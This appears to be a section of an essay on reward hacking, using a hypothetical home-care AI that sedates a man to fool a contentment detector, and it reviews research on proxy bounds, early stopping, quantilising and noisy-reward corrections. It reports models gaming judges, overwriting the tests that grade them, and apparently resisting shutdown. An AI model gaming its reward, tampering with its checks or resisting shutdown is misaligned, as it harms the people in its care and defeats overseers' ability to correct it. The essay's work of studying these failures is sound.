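| An oracle score beside the training reward | Interview results plotted next to the detector's scores |
| Random-reward and format-only baselines | A copy trained on coin tosses in simulation |
| Several runs and more than one family of models | Assistants built on different language models |
| Results for each problem and category | Results for each household |

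Suppose a social worker's interviews cover 200 good days and 20 bad ones, and the detector errs on 20% of each. The estimate of J is 0.6, with a margin of error of about 0.18 either way. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from having only 20 bad days. A well-run home has few bad days, so the false-positive rate is the hardest figure to estimate precisely, although an exploitable false positive is the error that does the most damage.

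### Oracles for welfare

In mathematics the oracle is an answer key, but for welfare the designer has to choose among imperfect measurements that are each more accurate than the detector.

One option is to ask the man a week later whether he is glad of how he spent a particular day. He can take account of what happened afterwards, and if he is no longer sedated he can object to having been drugged. But his memory may be poor, and the assistant talks to him every day, so it can influence what he remembers and how he describes it. If a human carer took over for a few days before the interview, the drug would wear off and the assistant's influence would be interrupted, but this would cost several days' wages.

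Standard questionnaires about wellbeing use the same wording for everyone, so the designer can compare the man with similar people who have no assistant. Without that comparison, an ordinary decline with age might look like the assistant's fault, or good care might hide it. One person's scores change slowly and for many reasons, so questionnaires are better for judging a hundred assistants over a year than one assistant over a month. The answers also depend on the respondent's state of mind, and a man too drowsy to care may tick "satisfied" for every question.

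Behavioural measures avoid some of these problems because they do not depend on what anyone says. The designer could count the phone calls the man makes unprompted, his falls and his hospital admissions, or could offer him a different assistant and see whether he takes it. Sedation would probably reduce his calls, but he might also call less because his daughter has moved in. A change in behaviour is therefore a more reliable guide to where to investigate than to what is wrong.

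Each measure fails differently, so disagreement between them is informative. In Milli and colleagues' audit of Twitter, for example, comparison with readers' stated preferences showed that the engagement ranking failed on political posts, which a single average would have hidden. If the detector classifies the old man as content on more and more days while he telephones fewer people, somebody should visit him, even though nobody yet knows which signal is right.

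Agreement is much weaker evidence than disagreement. Write each measure as

welfare + shared error + its own error.

Subtracting one measure from another cancels the error they share, so no comparison between them can reveal it. Suppose welfare and the shared error each have a variance of 1, and each measure's own error has a variance of 0.5. The two measures then have a correlation of 0.8. A designer who assumed that their errors were independent would infer that each has a correlation of 0.89 with welfare, when the actual correlation is 0.63.

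Automatic judges often make the same errors. Gupta and Joshi report that nine leading language models, used as judges, carried about as much information as two independent votes. A correlation of 0.44 between the errors of every pair of judges would be enough to cause this, and at that correlation, adding more judges could never raise the total above about 2.3 votes. Gleave and colleagues suggest that when the true reward is unknown, designers can group similar learned rewards and put more trust in the larger groups, since several methods arrived at the same result. That reasoning is sound only if the methods do not share their mistakes. Rewards learned from the same people's ratings would all reflect those people's liking for flattery.

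Human measures of welfare can also share an error. An old man's own answers, his daughter's impression and a detector trained on carers' labels could all record resignation as contentment, because he and everyone around him expect little of old age. Adding another person with the same expectations would make the result look more certain without making it more accurate.

To find an error that several measures share, a designer needs cases where the truth is known some other way. Patients sedated before an operation, who agree to be filmed and questioned, would provide one such case. Any measure that rates them as thriving has the error, even if it agrees with the other measures. But this method only works for errors that somebody has already thought of.

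## How far a proxy of given reliability can be optimised

A detector's correlation with welfare, measured on recordings of ordinary care, can be relied on only while the assistant's care resembles the care in those recordings. Whether a correlation of 0.8 is high enough therefore depends on how far training will move the assistant away from ordinary care. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proves a bound that combines the correlation with the size of that move.

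### A guarantee that shrinks with distance

"Correlated Proxies: A New Definition and Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking" defines a proxy as r-correlated if it has a correlation of r, above zero, with the true reward across the situations and actions that the reference policy produces. Such a proxy can still be very wrong about anything the reference policy rarely does.

They measure the distance between the trained system and the reference policy by the chi-squared divergence,

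χ² = Σ P(y)²/Q(y) − 1,

where Q(y) is how often the reference policy produces a situation and action y, and P(y) is how often the trained system does. The divergence is zero if nothing has changed. If one kind of day made up a fraction q of the recordings and training turns it into every day, the divergence is 1/q − 1, which is 99 for a kind of day that made up 1%.

With each gain measured in standard deviations of that reward under the reference policy, the bound is

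true gain ≥ [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)] / r.

Suppose r is 0.8 and training raises the proxy by 1. At a divergence of 1, the square root is 0.6, so the true reward rose by at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. At a divergence of 4, the square root is 1.2, which is more than the proxy gain, so the true reward may have fallen.

The bound is cautious. The proxy gain cannot exceed the square root of the divergence, so a divergence of 1 allows a proxy gain of at most 1, and at that maximum the true gain is exactly 0.8. But a sharper calculation from the same information does not extend the guarantee to larger divergences. For a proxy gain of 1, the guarantee ends at a divergence of 1/(1 − r²).

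| Correlation under the reference policy | Divergence at which the guarantee runs out | Rarest kind of day that could safely become every day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 43% of recorded days |
| 0.8 | 2.8 | 26% |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 16% |
| 0.95 | 10 | 9% |
| 0.99 | 50 | 2% |
| 0.999 | 500 | 0.2% |

A proxy gain of 2 would allow four times the divergence. If the system does something that never happened under the reference policy, the divergence is infinite, and no correlation below 1 is high enough.

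The sedation-blind detector had a correlation of 0.95 with the truth in recordings where carers sedated someone on 1% of days. Sedating the old man every day would raise its score by only 0.33 standard deviations, while the square-root term would be about 3.2. If the designer subtracted that term from the reward, training would not reward the assistant for sedating him more often, even if nobody had thought of sedatives.

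The same precaution would obstruct optimisation of the noisy detector's score. The detector's correlation was only 0.42, although it correctly ranks real help above sedation. If the assistant stopped its occasional sedation, the detector's score would rise by about 0.01, but the subtracted term would be about 0.09, so the assistant would score higher by carrying on as before. A correlation does not show whether errors are random or exploitable, so the bound has to allow for the worst errors consistent with it, and the designer gives up safe improvements as a result.

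The designer also has to estimate r, and a sample can make it look much too high. Suppose the detector measures welfare perfectly on ordinary days, but on one day in 10,000 the man is in agony, 1,000 units below average on a scale where ordinary days have a standard deviation of 1. If the detector scores that day as average, the true correlation is about 0.1. A test on 1,000 days would have about a 90% chance of including no such days, and the designer would then measure a correlation of 1.

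### What the penalty achieved in simulations

Laidlaw and colleagues turned the subtracted term into a training penalty. One difference from the usual KL penalty is that it uses the chi-squared divergence, which rises much faster when a system does something that was very rare before. In the earlier heavy-tailed example, the KL divergence fell from 0.15 to 0.0003 as the exploits became rarer and more extreme, but the chi-squared divergence would rise from about 100,000 to about 100 million.

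The other difference is that their penalty applies to how often the system ends up in each situation, as well as to what it does there. In their simulation of diabetes care, the proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gave only slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step still took the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. They prove that penalising only the choice of actions cannot, in general, guarantee any improvement. For a chatbot that answers one question at a time, the two kinds of penalty are the same.

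They tested the penalties on five tasks. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better. Traffic and glucose rewards are in thousands.

| Task | Reference policy | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy, KL penalty on actions | Proxy, chi-squared penalty on situations and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
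| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot answers | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |

Optimising the proxy did worse than the reference policy on every task without a penalty, and better on every task with the chi-squared penalty. The penalised system achieved about 85% of the available improvement in traffic and glucose control, but only 11% in the epidemic task, where the proxy left out political cost. In the chatbot test, a larger reward model was used in place of human judgement, and the chi-squared penalty's advantage over the usual KL penalty was smaller than the spread between the KL runs.

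These results probably overstate how well the method would work in practice, because each figure comes from whichever penalty strength gave the highest true reward. A designer working on welfare could not choose the strength that way without being able to measure true welfare. The theory gives a recommended strength based on r, but Laidlaw and colleagues tried a wide range around it. They also had to estimate the divergence by training a second network to distinguish the system's behaviour from the reference policy's, so in practice the guarantee depends on how accurate that network is.

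### Stopping when welfare starts to fall

A designer can also stop optimising the proxy early. Neth describes a version of this for people who cannot measure the true reward but can tell whether it is rising or falling. They optimise their best proxy, stop when the true reward starts to fall, try to build a better proxy and begin again. Neth likens this to the early stopping that Karwowski and colleagues suggested for reinforcement learning in 2024.

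Early stopping suits a proxy that helps at first and does harm later, as proxies that leave something out often do. In the example of comfort and company, stopping when welfare peaks would leave the man who began with 3 units of each only 0.06 short of the best possible welfare, and the man who began with 2 units of each 0.64 short.

With the sedation-blind detector, welfare falls from the first round of training, so stopping early can only limit the loss. The fall is also hard to detect early. In the earlier calculation, the share of good days dropped from 89% to 83% over 20 rounds. The designer would need about 260 interviews before training and another 260 after it for that drop to reach twice its standard error. By round 40 the share had fallen to 54%, and 11 interviews each time would be enough, so a designer who can run only a few interviews would detect the harm only once it is severe.

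Frequent checks can also lead the designer to abandon a proxy that is working. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 20 independent checks have a 64% chance of at least one.

Neth finds the strategy plausible for public policy, though institutions can have legal reasons to carry on with a failing measure. For an AI system, the strategy also requires that the system let people switch it off. Neth notes some evidence that current language models resist shutdown, but says it is unclear how much of this is role-play.

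### Choosing at random from the best plans

Everitt and colleagues also suggest quantilising, which means choosing at random among high-scoring options. This limits optimisation without monitoring for harm. Laidlaw and colleagues credit it to a 2016 paper by Taylor. If the assistant picks from the top fraction q of the plans the reference policy might produce, no plan can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was under that policy. If carers sedated someone on 1% of days and q is 10%, the assistant will sedate the man on at most 10% of days, however highly the detector rates sedation.

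With the scorer described earlier, which is exact for 999 plans in 1,000 and hugely overrates the rest, average welfare depends heavily on q. Plans in the top 10% have an average welfare of 1.74, and those in the top 1% average 2.43, slightly below the 2.67 they would average with a perfect scorer. But the top 0.1% consists entirely of overrated plans, whose average welfare is zero. To choose q well, a designer has to know roughly how common the overrated plans are.

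Quantilising suits large errors that are rare under the reference policy. It protects much less against a harm that carers already cause on one day in ten, because plans with that harm could fill the entire top 10%. When errors are small and random, quantilising wastes part of a useful signal. With the noisy scorer, choosing from the top 1% gives an average welfare of 1.88, compared with 2.72 for the best of 10,000 plans. A quantilising assistant will also never find a good plan that no carer would have tried.

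The limit applies to whole plans. If the assistant quantilised each decision separately with q at 10%, a harm that required three bad decisions in a row could become 1,000 times as likely.

### Several proxies and pessimism

Neth also mentions requiring the system to do well on every proxy in a set, citing Coste and colleagues. With graded scores, a designer can use the lowest score in the set, or subtract a penalty when the scores disagree. Both methods are pessimistic, because they rate a plan below its average score when the proxies disagree about it.

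The right way to combine proxies depends on the kind of error they make. Suppose five noisy detectors each err on 20% of days, independently of one another, so each has a Youden index (J) of 0.6.

| Rule for paying the assistant | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector says "content" | 20% | 20% | 0.60 |
| At least three of five say "content" | 6% | 6% | 0.88 |
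| All five say "content" | 0.03% | 67% | 0.33 |

For random errors, the majority rule is clearly better. Requiring all five to agree almost eliminates false positives, but it withholds the reward on two out of three good days, which slows learning. But if the assistant finds a trick that always fools three of the five, the majority rule will reward it every time, and the unanimous rule only 4% of the time.

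Neither rule helps with an error that all five detectors share, because pessimism relies on disagreement between detectors as a warning. Neth similarly points out that even a whole set of proxies can miss a feature that nobody can measure.

More careful ways of combining judges have had mixed results. Gupta and Joshi report that one method beat majority voting on most tests and cancelled the effect of two phrases that fooled the judges. In another study, such methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the judges' actual votes and independent votes. Neither study tried its methods in training.

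Designers can retrain the judge to resist exploits that someone has already found. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, retraining cut the average number of wrongly approved answers during training from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses that had occurred with the original judge. But a new search still found inputs that fooled the retrained judges between 8.75% and 31% of the time.

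### Correcting for known error rates

If errors are random and the designer knows how often they occur, it is possible to correct for them without restraining the system. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, developed two such methods. Their backward correction replaces the observed reward with

(observed reward − a)/J,

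where a is the false-positive rate. For the noisy detector, with a = 0.2 and J = 0.6, a payment of 1 becomes 1.33 and a payment of 0 becomes −0.33. A good day then earns 0.8 × 1.33 − 0.2 × 0.33 = 1 on average, and a bad day earns 0, just as with a perfect detector. The price is more scatter, because dividing by J magnifies the noise along with the signal. At a J of 0.1 it magnifies both tenfold.

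Their forward correction avoids the division and needs only the false-negative rate, b. It weights each training update by b if the detector gave a reward and by b − 1 if it did not. These weights average zero for good days and −J for bad ones, so on average training pushes the system away from bad days, but more weakly when J is small.

Random errors don't change the ranking of plans, so neither correction changes which plan looks best. Egashira and colleagues describe the correction as effectively a change in the learning rate. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the usual rescaling of rewards within each group of answers would cancel their corrections, and they omit it. The size of the reward still matters when training also uses a KL penalty, because noise shrinks the reward but not the penalty.

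Their most realistic experiment used a mathematics checker that often rejects correct answers written in an unusual form. To estimate the false-negative rate, they had a small language model recheck about a tenth of the rejected answers. With the forward correction, four models' average scores over six tests were 1.4 to 2.4 points higher than with the checker alone. Giving credit for the rejected answers that the small model judged correct, without applying the correction, lowered the average for three of the four.

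A test with artificial errors gave a larger effect. The checker accepted 20% of wrong answers and rejected either 5% or 45% of right ones, depending on their format. Training without correction lowered the model's average score from 20.3 to 17.6, while training with the two corrections raised it to 31.2 and 31.9. The errors were not purely random, but J was positive for both formats (0.75 and 0.35), so right answers were always more likely to be accepted than wrong ones. The decline without correction is therefore surprising, and something else in the training set-up may have contributed to it.

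The corrections fail when errors depend on the system's actions in a way that reverses their ranking. On the recordings, the sedation-blind detector had a false-positive rate of about 9% and a J of 0.91. After the backward correction, sedation still earns 1 and real help about 0.89, so the assistant still prefers sedation. Cai and colleagues show that a bias remains whenever the errors vary with the system's choices, and they recommend also improving the checker then.

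In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang replaced half of an answer key with a model's own wrong answers. The forward correction and four other improved training methods did about as well as ordinary training, and all finished more than three points below training on a correct key. Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction failed even with the true error rates.

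An average error rate does not help here because it does not show which questions have the wrong answer key. Half of the questions reward the right answer, and the others reward a mistake the model was already inclined to make. When the whole key was wrong, the model earned a much higher average reward and its answers became less varied. Zhu and Kang describe this as a loop of confirmation bias.

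Correcting the labels did work. Zhu and Kang checked 600 database questions by hand and corrected 372 of them. Models trained on the original questions were 5% to 12% less accurate than models trained on the corrected ones. For the home-care assistant, the equivalent would be to replace doubtful labels with the results of careful interviews, which costs money but doesn't give up any improvement.

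### How often an oracle has to step in

In arithmetic experiments, Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty checker with a correct one at regular intervals during training. For triggers that had made learning stall, using the correct checker on one step in ten was enough to make the stall temporary. For the "python" trigger, occasional use of the correct checker slowed the collapse only slightly, and it had to be used on every second step to prevent the collapse.

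Even then, the models usually kept producing the trigger. They learned to combine it with correct arithmetic. Because the faulty checker then approved every answer, only the training steps with the correct checker still affected what the models learned. This was harmless in arithmetic because an extra word does not change the sum. But sedation cannot coexist with good care, so a model that kept sedating the old man could not also care for him well.

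Checking this often would also be much harder for welfare. Each step used 256 answers and a run lasted 500 steps, so the correct checker would judge 12,800 answers if used at one step in ten and 64,000 at one step in two. A program can do that easily, but a social worker cannot conduct 64,000 interviews.

Fewer might be enough for the assistant. Suppose an interview replaces the detector's output on a random share f of days. The interview always exposes sedation, so sedation earns 1 − f on average, while real help still earns 0.9. Help earns more once f exceeds 10%. If the man were so ill that help worked on only four days in ten, f would have to exceed 60%.

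The designer could hold fewer interviews by attaching a large penalty to the bad days they reveal. If the assistant received a reward of −9 instead of 0 for such a day, interviews on slightly more than 1% of days would be enough in the first case. But the rewards would then vary much more, and the assistant would sometimes be penalised even when it had done its best.

Interviews are also more useful where the proxy is likely to be wrong. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of models that learned from the answer they gave most often to each problem. Correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented a collapse if the researchers chose those problems carefully, but not if they chose them at random. The designer might therefore interview the man more often after days that few carers would have arranged. But the assistant must not be able to predict the interviews, or it could learn to give him good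 care only on the days he will be asked about.

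## Deciding which errors to accept

Interviews can expose only some of a detector's mistakes, so the designer of the home-care assistant still has to choose which mistakes it should tend to make. Most detectors produce a score, and the designer picks the cut-off above which a day counts as good. A stricter cut-off produces fewer false positives but more false negatives. Signal detection theory is the standard mathematics for making this trade-off.

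### A threshold from the costs of error

Let q be the probability, given the detector's score, that a day served the old man's welfare. A false positive costs F and a false negative costs N. Rewarding the assistant then has an expected cost of (1 − q) × F, and withholding the reward has an expected cost of q × N. Rewarding is cheaper when

q > F/(F + N).

If a false positive is nine times as bad as a false negative, the threshold is 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9, so the assistant should receive a reward only when the chance that the day was good exceeds 90%.

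To turn this into a cut-off, suppose that 90% of days are good and that scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 around an average of 2 on good days and 0 on bad days.

| Cut-off | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Positive readings that are right | Cost per 1,000 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.3% | 94.6% | 470 |
| 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 97.9% | 286 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 50% | 99.5% | 470 |
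| 3 | 0.1% | 84.1% | 99.9% | 758 |

The best cut-off is 1, because a day that scores exactly 1 has a 90% chance of being good. Days with higher scores are more likely to be good, so 97.9% of all positive readings are right.

The best cut-off also depends on how common good days are. If only half the man's days were good, the best cut-off would be about 2.1 with the two errors weighted as before, and the assistant would go unrewarded on 54% of his good days. The rule therefore rewards good days least often in the homes that most need improvement.

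### Smoke detectors, snakes and suitors

Some biologists think that evolution set thresholds this way. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, argues that panic, pain and coughing do little harm compared with the dangers they protect against, so a well-regulated body will often produce them when nothing is wrong. Suppose an animal hears a noise that might be a lion. Running away uses 100 calories and an attack does as much harm as losing 10,000, so running is worthwhile whenever the chance of a lion exceeds 1%. The rule above gives the same threshold. An animal that stays put and is attacked has saved the 100 calories it would have used to run, so N is 9,900.

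When a noise barely reaches the threshold, 99% of the animal's responses will be false alarms. Louder noises are more likely to be lions, so false alarms make up less than 99% of all responses, contrary to Nesse's conclusion.

Haselton and Buss (2000), in *Error Management Theory*, extended the argument to beliefs about other people. They proposed that where one error was consistently more harmful during human evolution, people now lean towards the less harmful one, even if they make more mistakes overall. Haselton and Nettle (2006), in *The Paranoid Optimist*, show that this bias can go in either direction. If mistaking a snake for a stick does 50 times as much harm as the opposite mistake, people should step back from anything with more than about a 2% chance of being a snake. A woman judging whether a man will stay and help to raise a child should lean towards doubt. In one of their examples,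 desertion does her 30 units of harm and turning away a faithful man does 5, so she should believe him only if the probability that he will stay exceeds 86%.

Haselton and Buss tested the second prediction on 217 students. On a seven-point scale, women rated men's avoidance of commitment at 4.52, while men rated it at 3.96. This fits the theory, but nobody can measure commitment directly, so the study could compare the women's ratings only with the men's own. All the questions were about avoiding commitment, which may have steered the answers. A second study, designed to remove that problem, found the same bias.

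The theory's best-known prediction is that men overestimate women's sexual interest. Obrecht and Agrillo (2026), in *Overperceiving desire, underestimating age*, report that researchers have replicated this in several cultures, but that men in long-term relationships tend to underestimate it. The participants' average age across 83 studies was 22.9, so the evidence is mostly about students. The consequences of the errors may not explain the bias. Samara, Roth and Kret (2021), in *The Role of Emotion Projection, Sexual Desire, and Self-Rated Attractiveness*, discuss the suggestion that men project their own interest onto women, which would produce the same bias however harmful each error was.

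A deeper criticism is that people can lean towards the less harmful error without believing anything false. *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs* (Efferson, McKay and Fehr, 2020) gives the example of a gamble with a 1% chance of winning $10,000 and a 99% chance of losing $1. Someone who accepts it can know the exact odds, even though they will usually lose. In the paper's experiment, a cue intended to trigger an evolved bias had no detectable effect on choices, while the paper's model and experiment both indicated that present costs affect choices. *The subtleties of error management* (McKay and Efferson, 2010) had argued that error management theory adds something to ordinary decision theory only if people's capacity for accurate beliefs is limited.

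If a designer wants caution, it is better to train the detector to estimate q as accurately as possible and set a cautious threshold than to train it to underestimate contentment, which would make its readings wrong for every other purpose. With accurate estimates, the designer can change the threshold when the harm from each kind of error changes, and can check whether days rated at 90% are good nine times in ten.

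A distress detector should respond to weak evidence, because if the assistant misses the man's distress, he may lie on the floor all night. A contentment detector should require strong evidence, because wrongly classifying him as content rewards poor care. Both rules guard against believing that he is well when he isn't. People seem to judge their partners similarly. According to *Half Empty and Half Full?*, a study of couples, people tend to underestimate a partner's expressions of love and overestimate a partner's criticism, and error management theory is a common explanation.

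Opposite leanings do not protect him from sedation, which makes his face look content and suppresses any sign of distress. A sensitive distress detector is safer when used to alert a person than when used to penalize the assistant in training. If the assistant lost reward every time the detector fired, it might learn to keep the man away from sad films and old friends' funerals.

### When training changes the cases

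A fixed threshold works for detecting snakes because sticks do not come to look more like snakes after someone mistakes them for one. Suitors, however, can adapt to how they are judged. Haselton and Buss suggest that scepticism did women little harm because a committed man would respond by showing his commitment more often, but an uncommitted man could do that too. Haselton and Nettle note that a person being judged may deceive the judge. Like a suitor, an assistant in training can adapt to the detector, because training reinforces whatever it accepts.

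Suppose that before training 90% of people are content, and that the detector fires on 95% of them and on 10% of the rest. The probability that a positive reading is right is

(0.9 × 0.95)/(0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.10) = 98.8%,

which is comfortably above the 0.9 threshold. After training, half the cases are lookalikes, such as sedated people, who always make the detector fire. Even if everybody else is content, the probability is now

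(0.5 × 0.95)/(0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 1) = 48.7%.

The detector responds to each kind of person as it did before, but more than half of its positive readings are now wrong. If the designer follows its own rule, it should stop giving rewards for those readings.

Tightening the cut-off can make this worse. If the lookalikes score higher than people who are really content, a stricter cut-off excludes the content people first. Suppose only half of them still pass. Before training, the stricter cut-off would have made positive readings more reliable, but after training it lowers the share that are correct from 48.7% to 33.3%. It also strengthens the incentive to sedate, because real care is now rewarded only half the time while sedation is still rewarded every time.

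The threshold rule assumes that each error does a fixed amount of harm, as a false alarm does for Nesse's animal. But a reward to the assistant affects the old man only through the behaviour it teaches. The harm from a false positive is therefore roughly the harm of one wrongly rewarded day multiplied by the number of extra days like it that the assistant then produces. That number is close to zero for a random error, but for an exploitable one it can include every day until somebody notices.

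If one day of sedation does as much harm as one false negative, and sedation would continue until a social worker's visit in 30 days, the threshold is 30/31, or about 0.97. With yearly visits, it is 365/366, or about 0.997. Such high confidence is hardly justified on days unlike any in the detector's training data. The designer therefore gains more by arranging earlier visits, or by removing the means of producing the error, than by requiring a higher score. False negatives can also teach bad habits, such as keeping the man indoors because the camera does not cover the garden, and N should include the harm from those habits.

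### Errors about who counts

These calculations assume the system correctly identifies whose welfare matters. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* considers what happens if a machine with a drive like human sympathy gets this wrong. In a false negative, the machine is as indifferent to people as most people are to bacteria. In a false positive, it cares enough about the "welfare" of teddy bears to spend resources on them that could have helped somebody.

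Byrnes argues that people's innate detectors reliably include family members and exclude bacteria, but leave many cases open, such as flies, which some people care about and others don't. Someone who has always thought of bees as little machines may start to care about them after reading an essay, or because their friends do. The boundary of what people care about can therefore move even if the detectors still respond to the same things.

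Indifference to a person seems much worse than concern for a toy. The excluded person may lose everything, while one teddy bear in the old man's house might take up a few minutes of the assistant's day. If excluding someone who counts is 99 times as bad as including something that doesn't, the threshold rule would include anything with more than a 1% chance of counting.

But this comparison changes if the system can produce more of the things it wrongly cares about. An assistant that divided its attention equally between the man and one bear would give him half of it. If it then bought 98 more bears, because contented bears are easy to provide, he would get 1%. The false positive would then be exploitable, and the man would be neglected almost as badly as if the assistant had left him out. A limit on the total resources for doubtful cases would prevent this, and with such a limit it makes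 sense to err towards including too many of them.

Byrnes is inclined to have the machine's detectors respond to people and not to animals. Animals would then do well to the extent that people want them to, and he says people mostly want this when it requires no sacrifice. That qualification weakens the argument, because animals most need protection when treating them well is expensive, as with the pigs whose tails farmers cut short. He would deliberately accept false negatives about animals to get a simpler and more predictable system.

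Either error may be hard to correct later. If a machine mistakenly cares about teddy bears, the people who lose resources to them still matter to it, so their complaints may influence it. If it is indifferent to a group of people, their complaints may carry no weight, and they depend on others to speak for them, which won't help if the machine is indifferent to everyone. This is another reason to fear excluding people more than including bears. But a machine that cares about bears might also resist correction, since it would see the engineers as asking it to abandon someone.

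Byrnes's dilemma about whether a system should keep learning applies here too. If engineers had built a machine in 1800 with a fixed list of whose welfare counts, the list would probably have been bad. But if engineers fix nothing, they cannot predict whom a machine will care about after great changes in technology and understanding. For the home-care assistant, the designer can take the simpler step of testing the person detector before release on people it might miss, including wheelchair users, people who cannot speak and people with covered faces.

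### Positions on acceptable error

Several policies on reward errors are defensible, but the evidence from mathematics and code most supports tolerating random noise while refusing any false positive that the system can repeat. Random errors mostly slow learning, whereas a repeatable false positive can come to dominate the system's outputs. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that approved answers for opening with a stock phrase about reasoning. After a model was trained against this judge, 94% of its outputs consisted of "Thought Process:".

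A strict version of this policy would rule out every available proxy, because almost any facial expression, rating or questionnaire has some repeatable false positives, and nobody can show that a welfare signal has none. Some of those proxies would be harmless in practice, because systems do not always find the flaw. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which models could overwrite the tests that graded them. Only two of the eight trained by reinforcement learning alone learned to do so. A workable version would treat a false positive as unacceptable only if the system could plausibly learn to produce it and would earn more reward from it than from real help.

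Choosing the detector with the highest Youden index, J, requires no judgement about how bad each kind of error is. J also doesn't depend on how common good days are, and Rad and colleagues found that its sign predicts whether training improves or ruins a model. But the sedation-blind detector has the higher J on recordings of ordinary care, so choosing by J would select the wrong one. Rad and colleagues also note that error rates may drift during training, in which case J indicates only the current direction of learning.

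Their theory also predicts that when several kinds of answer are all correct, training converges on whichever was most common at the start. This matters more for welfare than for programming, where one right answer is enough, because a good life needs variety. If the detector counts both an outing and a day of television as good, and the assistant begins by offering mostly television, training with a high J could leave the man watching television every day.

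Some designers would favour precision, the share of positive readings that are right. This suits cases where a false positive does much more harm than a false negative. Gupta and Joshi cite a theoretical argument that an imperfect checker's performance when its false positives are close to zero limits the accuracy a system can reach with it. The experimental support is weaker, since the test by Plesner and colleagues could not show which error is worse.

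Precision also depends on the cases, as the fall from 98.8% to 48.7% shows, and a precise signal can still miss many correct cases. Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based mathematics checkers are right at least 99% of the time when they accept an answer, but on general science questions they accept only 35% to 58% of correct answers. In another study, correcting wrongful rejections raised a model's final score from 51.8 to 54.5. Similarly, a detector that registered contentment only in broad smiles might be very precise and still teach the assistant to ignore quiet pleasures.

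The case for refusing any irreversible error, such as a fatal dose, is that most of the other policies depend on finding and correcting mistakes. But this policy doesn't work as a threshold. Treating an irreversible error as infinitely bad would put the threshold at 1, which no evidence can reach, so the assistant would never earn a reward. Doing nothing can also be irreversible, for example if the man has a stroke and nobody calls an ambulance. The policy works better as a short list of actions that require a person's approval, with an exception for emergencies. The designer has to write that list, because an assistant that judged reversibility for itself could learn to classify irreversible actions as reversible.

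The most cautious policy is not to maximise a welfare proxy at all. The best argument for it is Byrnes's example of the machine that drugs everyone even though it reads their feelings correctly. He does not know how to give a machine a complicated goal stated in words, such as what people would want if they knew more. He thinks any goal it pursues single-mindedly has to be simple and concrete, or tied to people's feelings, and he has found none that would be both safe and useful. He would therefore add motives such as honesty and respect for people's wishes.

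In the comments on *Notes*, a reader suggested making machines averse to risk instead, so that they would prefer a small, certain reward to a gamble on taking control. But caution about its own reward does not make a machine careful about human welfare. Byrnes replied that a risk-averse machine would also prefer giving flattering advice, which people are sure to accept, to giving honest advice, which they might reject.

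The objection to giving up maximisation is that training still has to select for something. Honesty and respect need their own signals, which can fail in the same ways. An assistant with no information about welfare might also be honest and respectful but not very helpful. But a designer can keep the contentment detector as a monitor without rewarding the assistant for its readings, which then stay more informative because training does not push the assistant to trigger the detector's errors.

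### An order of decisions for the home-care assistant

These policies conflict less if the designer applies them to different decisions. It makes sense to start with actions whose harm nobody could undo. The designer can lock the medicine cabinet so that it releases only prescribed doses, and prevent the assistant from blocking the telephone or the front door. The lock keeps the assistant from giving unprescribed sedatives, however the detector scores sedated people, and neither measure requires an estimate of welfare.

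The designer must next decide whether to train on welfare at all. If the assistant already cares for the man adequately, it may be best to leave its training alone and use the detectors only to raise alarms. If training could improve his care a lot, the designer should look for false positives among the actions still available to the assistant. For example, the assistant might earn "content" by leaving the television on, asking him to smile, or examining him only after lunch. For each trick, the designer compares the average reward with the reward for real help. The noisy detector passes because it gives far less reward for bad days than for real help. A detector that always rewards some trick fails, however accurate it was on the recordings, unless the designer can also remove the trick.

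J is useful only for choosing between detectors that have already passed. The cost rule then sets the cut-off. The designer can pay for extra measurements that cost less than the welfare they save, and can use the correlation bound to limit how far training moves the assistant from ordinary care.

Before training starts, the designer should also decide what result would stop it. Because the dangerous errors are false positives, the most informative interviews are about days the detector labeled good. Suppose the social worker asks about ten of these days, and training stops if two or more turn out to have been bad. If 98.8% of positive readings are still right, the chance of stopping by mistake is about 0.6%. If that share has fallen to 48.7%, the chance of stopping is about 99%. A smaller fall, to 85%, would trigger the rule only about 46% of the time, so the designer should repeat the interviews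 and add up the results.

The designer also has to ask who bears the errors, because an average error rate may not show this. Across a thousand homes, a detector that misses 5% of good days might miss one in twenty in every home, or it might miss none in 950 homes and all of them in the other 50, perhaps because the residents there have Parkinson's disease, which can stiffen the face. If it also mistakes 10% of bad days for good ones in every home, J is −0.1 in those 50 homes, although it is 0.85 overall. An assistant that learned only from its own household would learn to give those residents bad days. Gupta and Joshi describe a similar pattern in a checker that rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems but 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter. The designer should measure error rates separately for people who are hard to read, and turn off the reward in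 any home where J is not clearly positive.

How much weight the threshold rule gives each error depends on both a value judgment and a factual estimate. The old man should have the main say in how bad a sedated or lonely day is compared with a good day that goes unrewarded. The engineers should estimate how many more sedated or lonely days a false positive would lead to. The company that sells the assistant should not make the value judgment alone, because it saves money whenever quiet residents count as content. Neither should his daughter, who might accept a lot of boredom for him in exchange for fewer falls when he would rather take the risk and go out.

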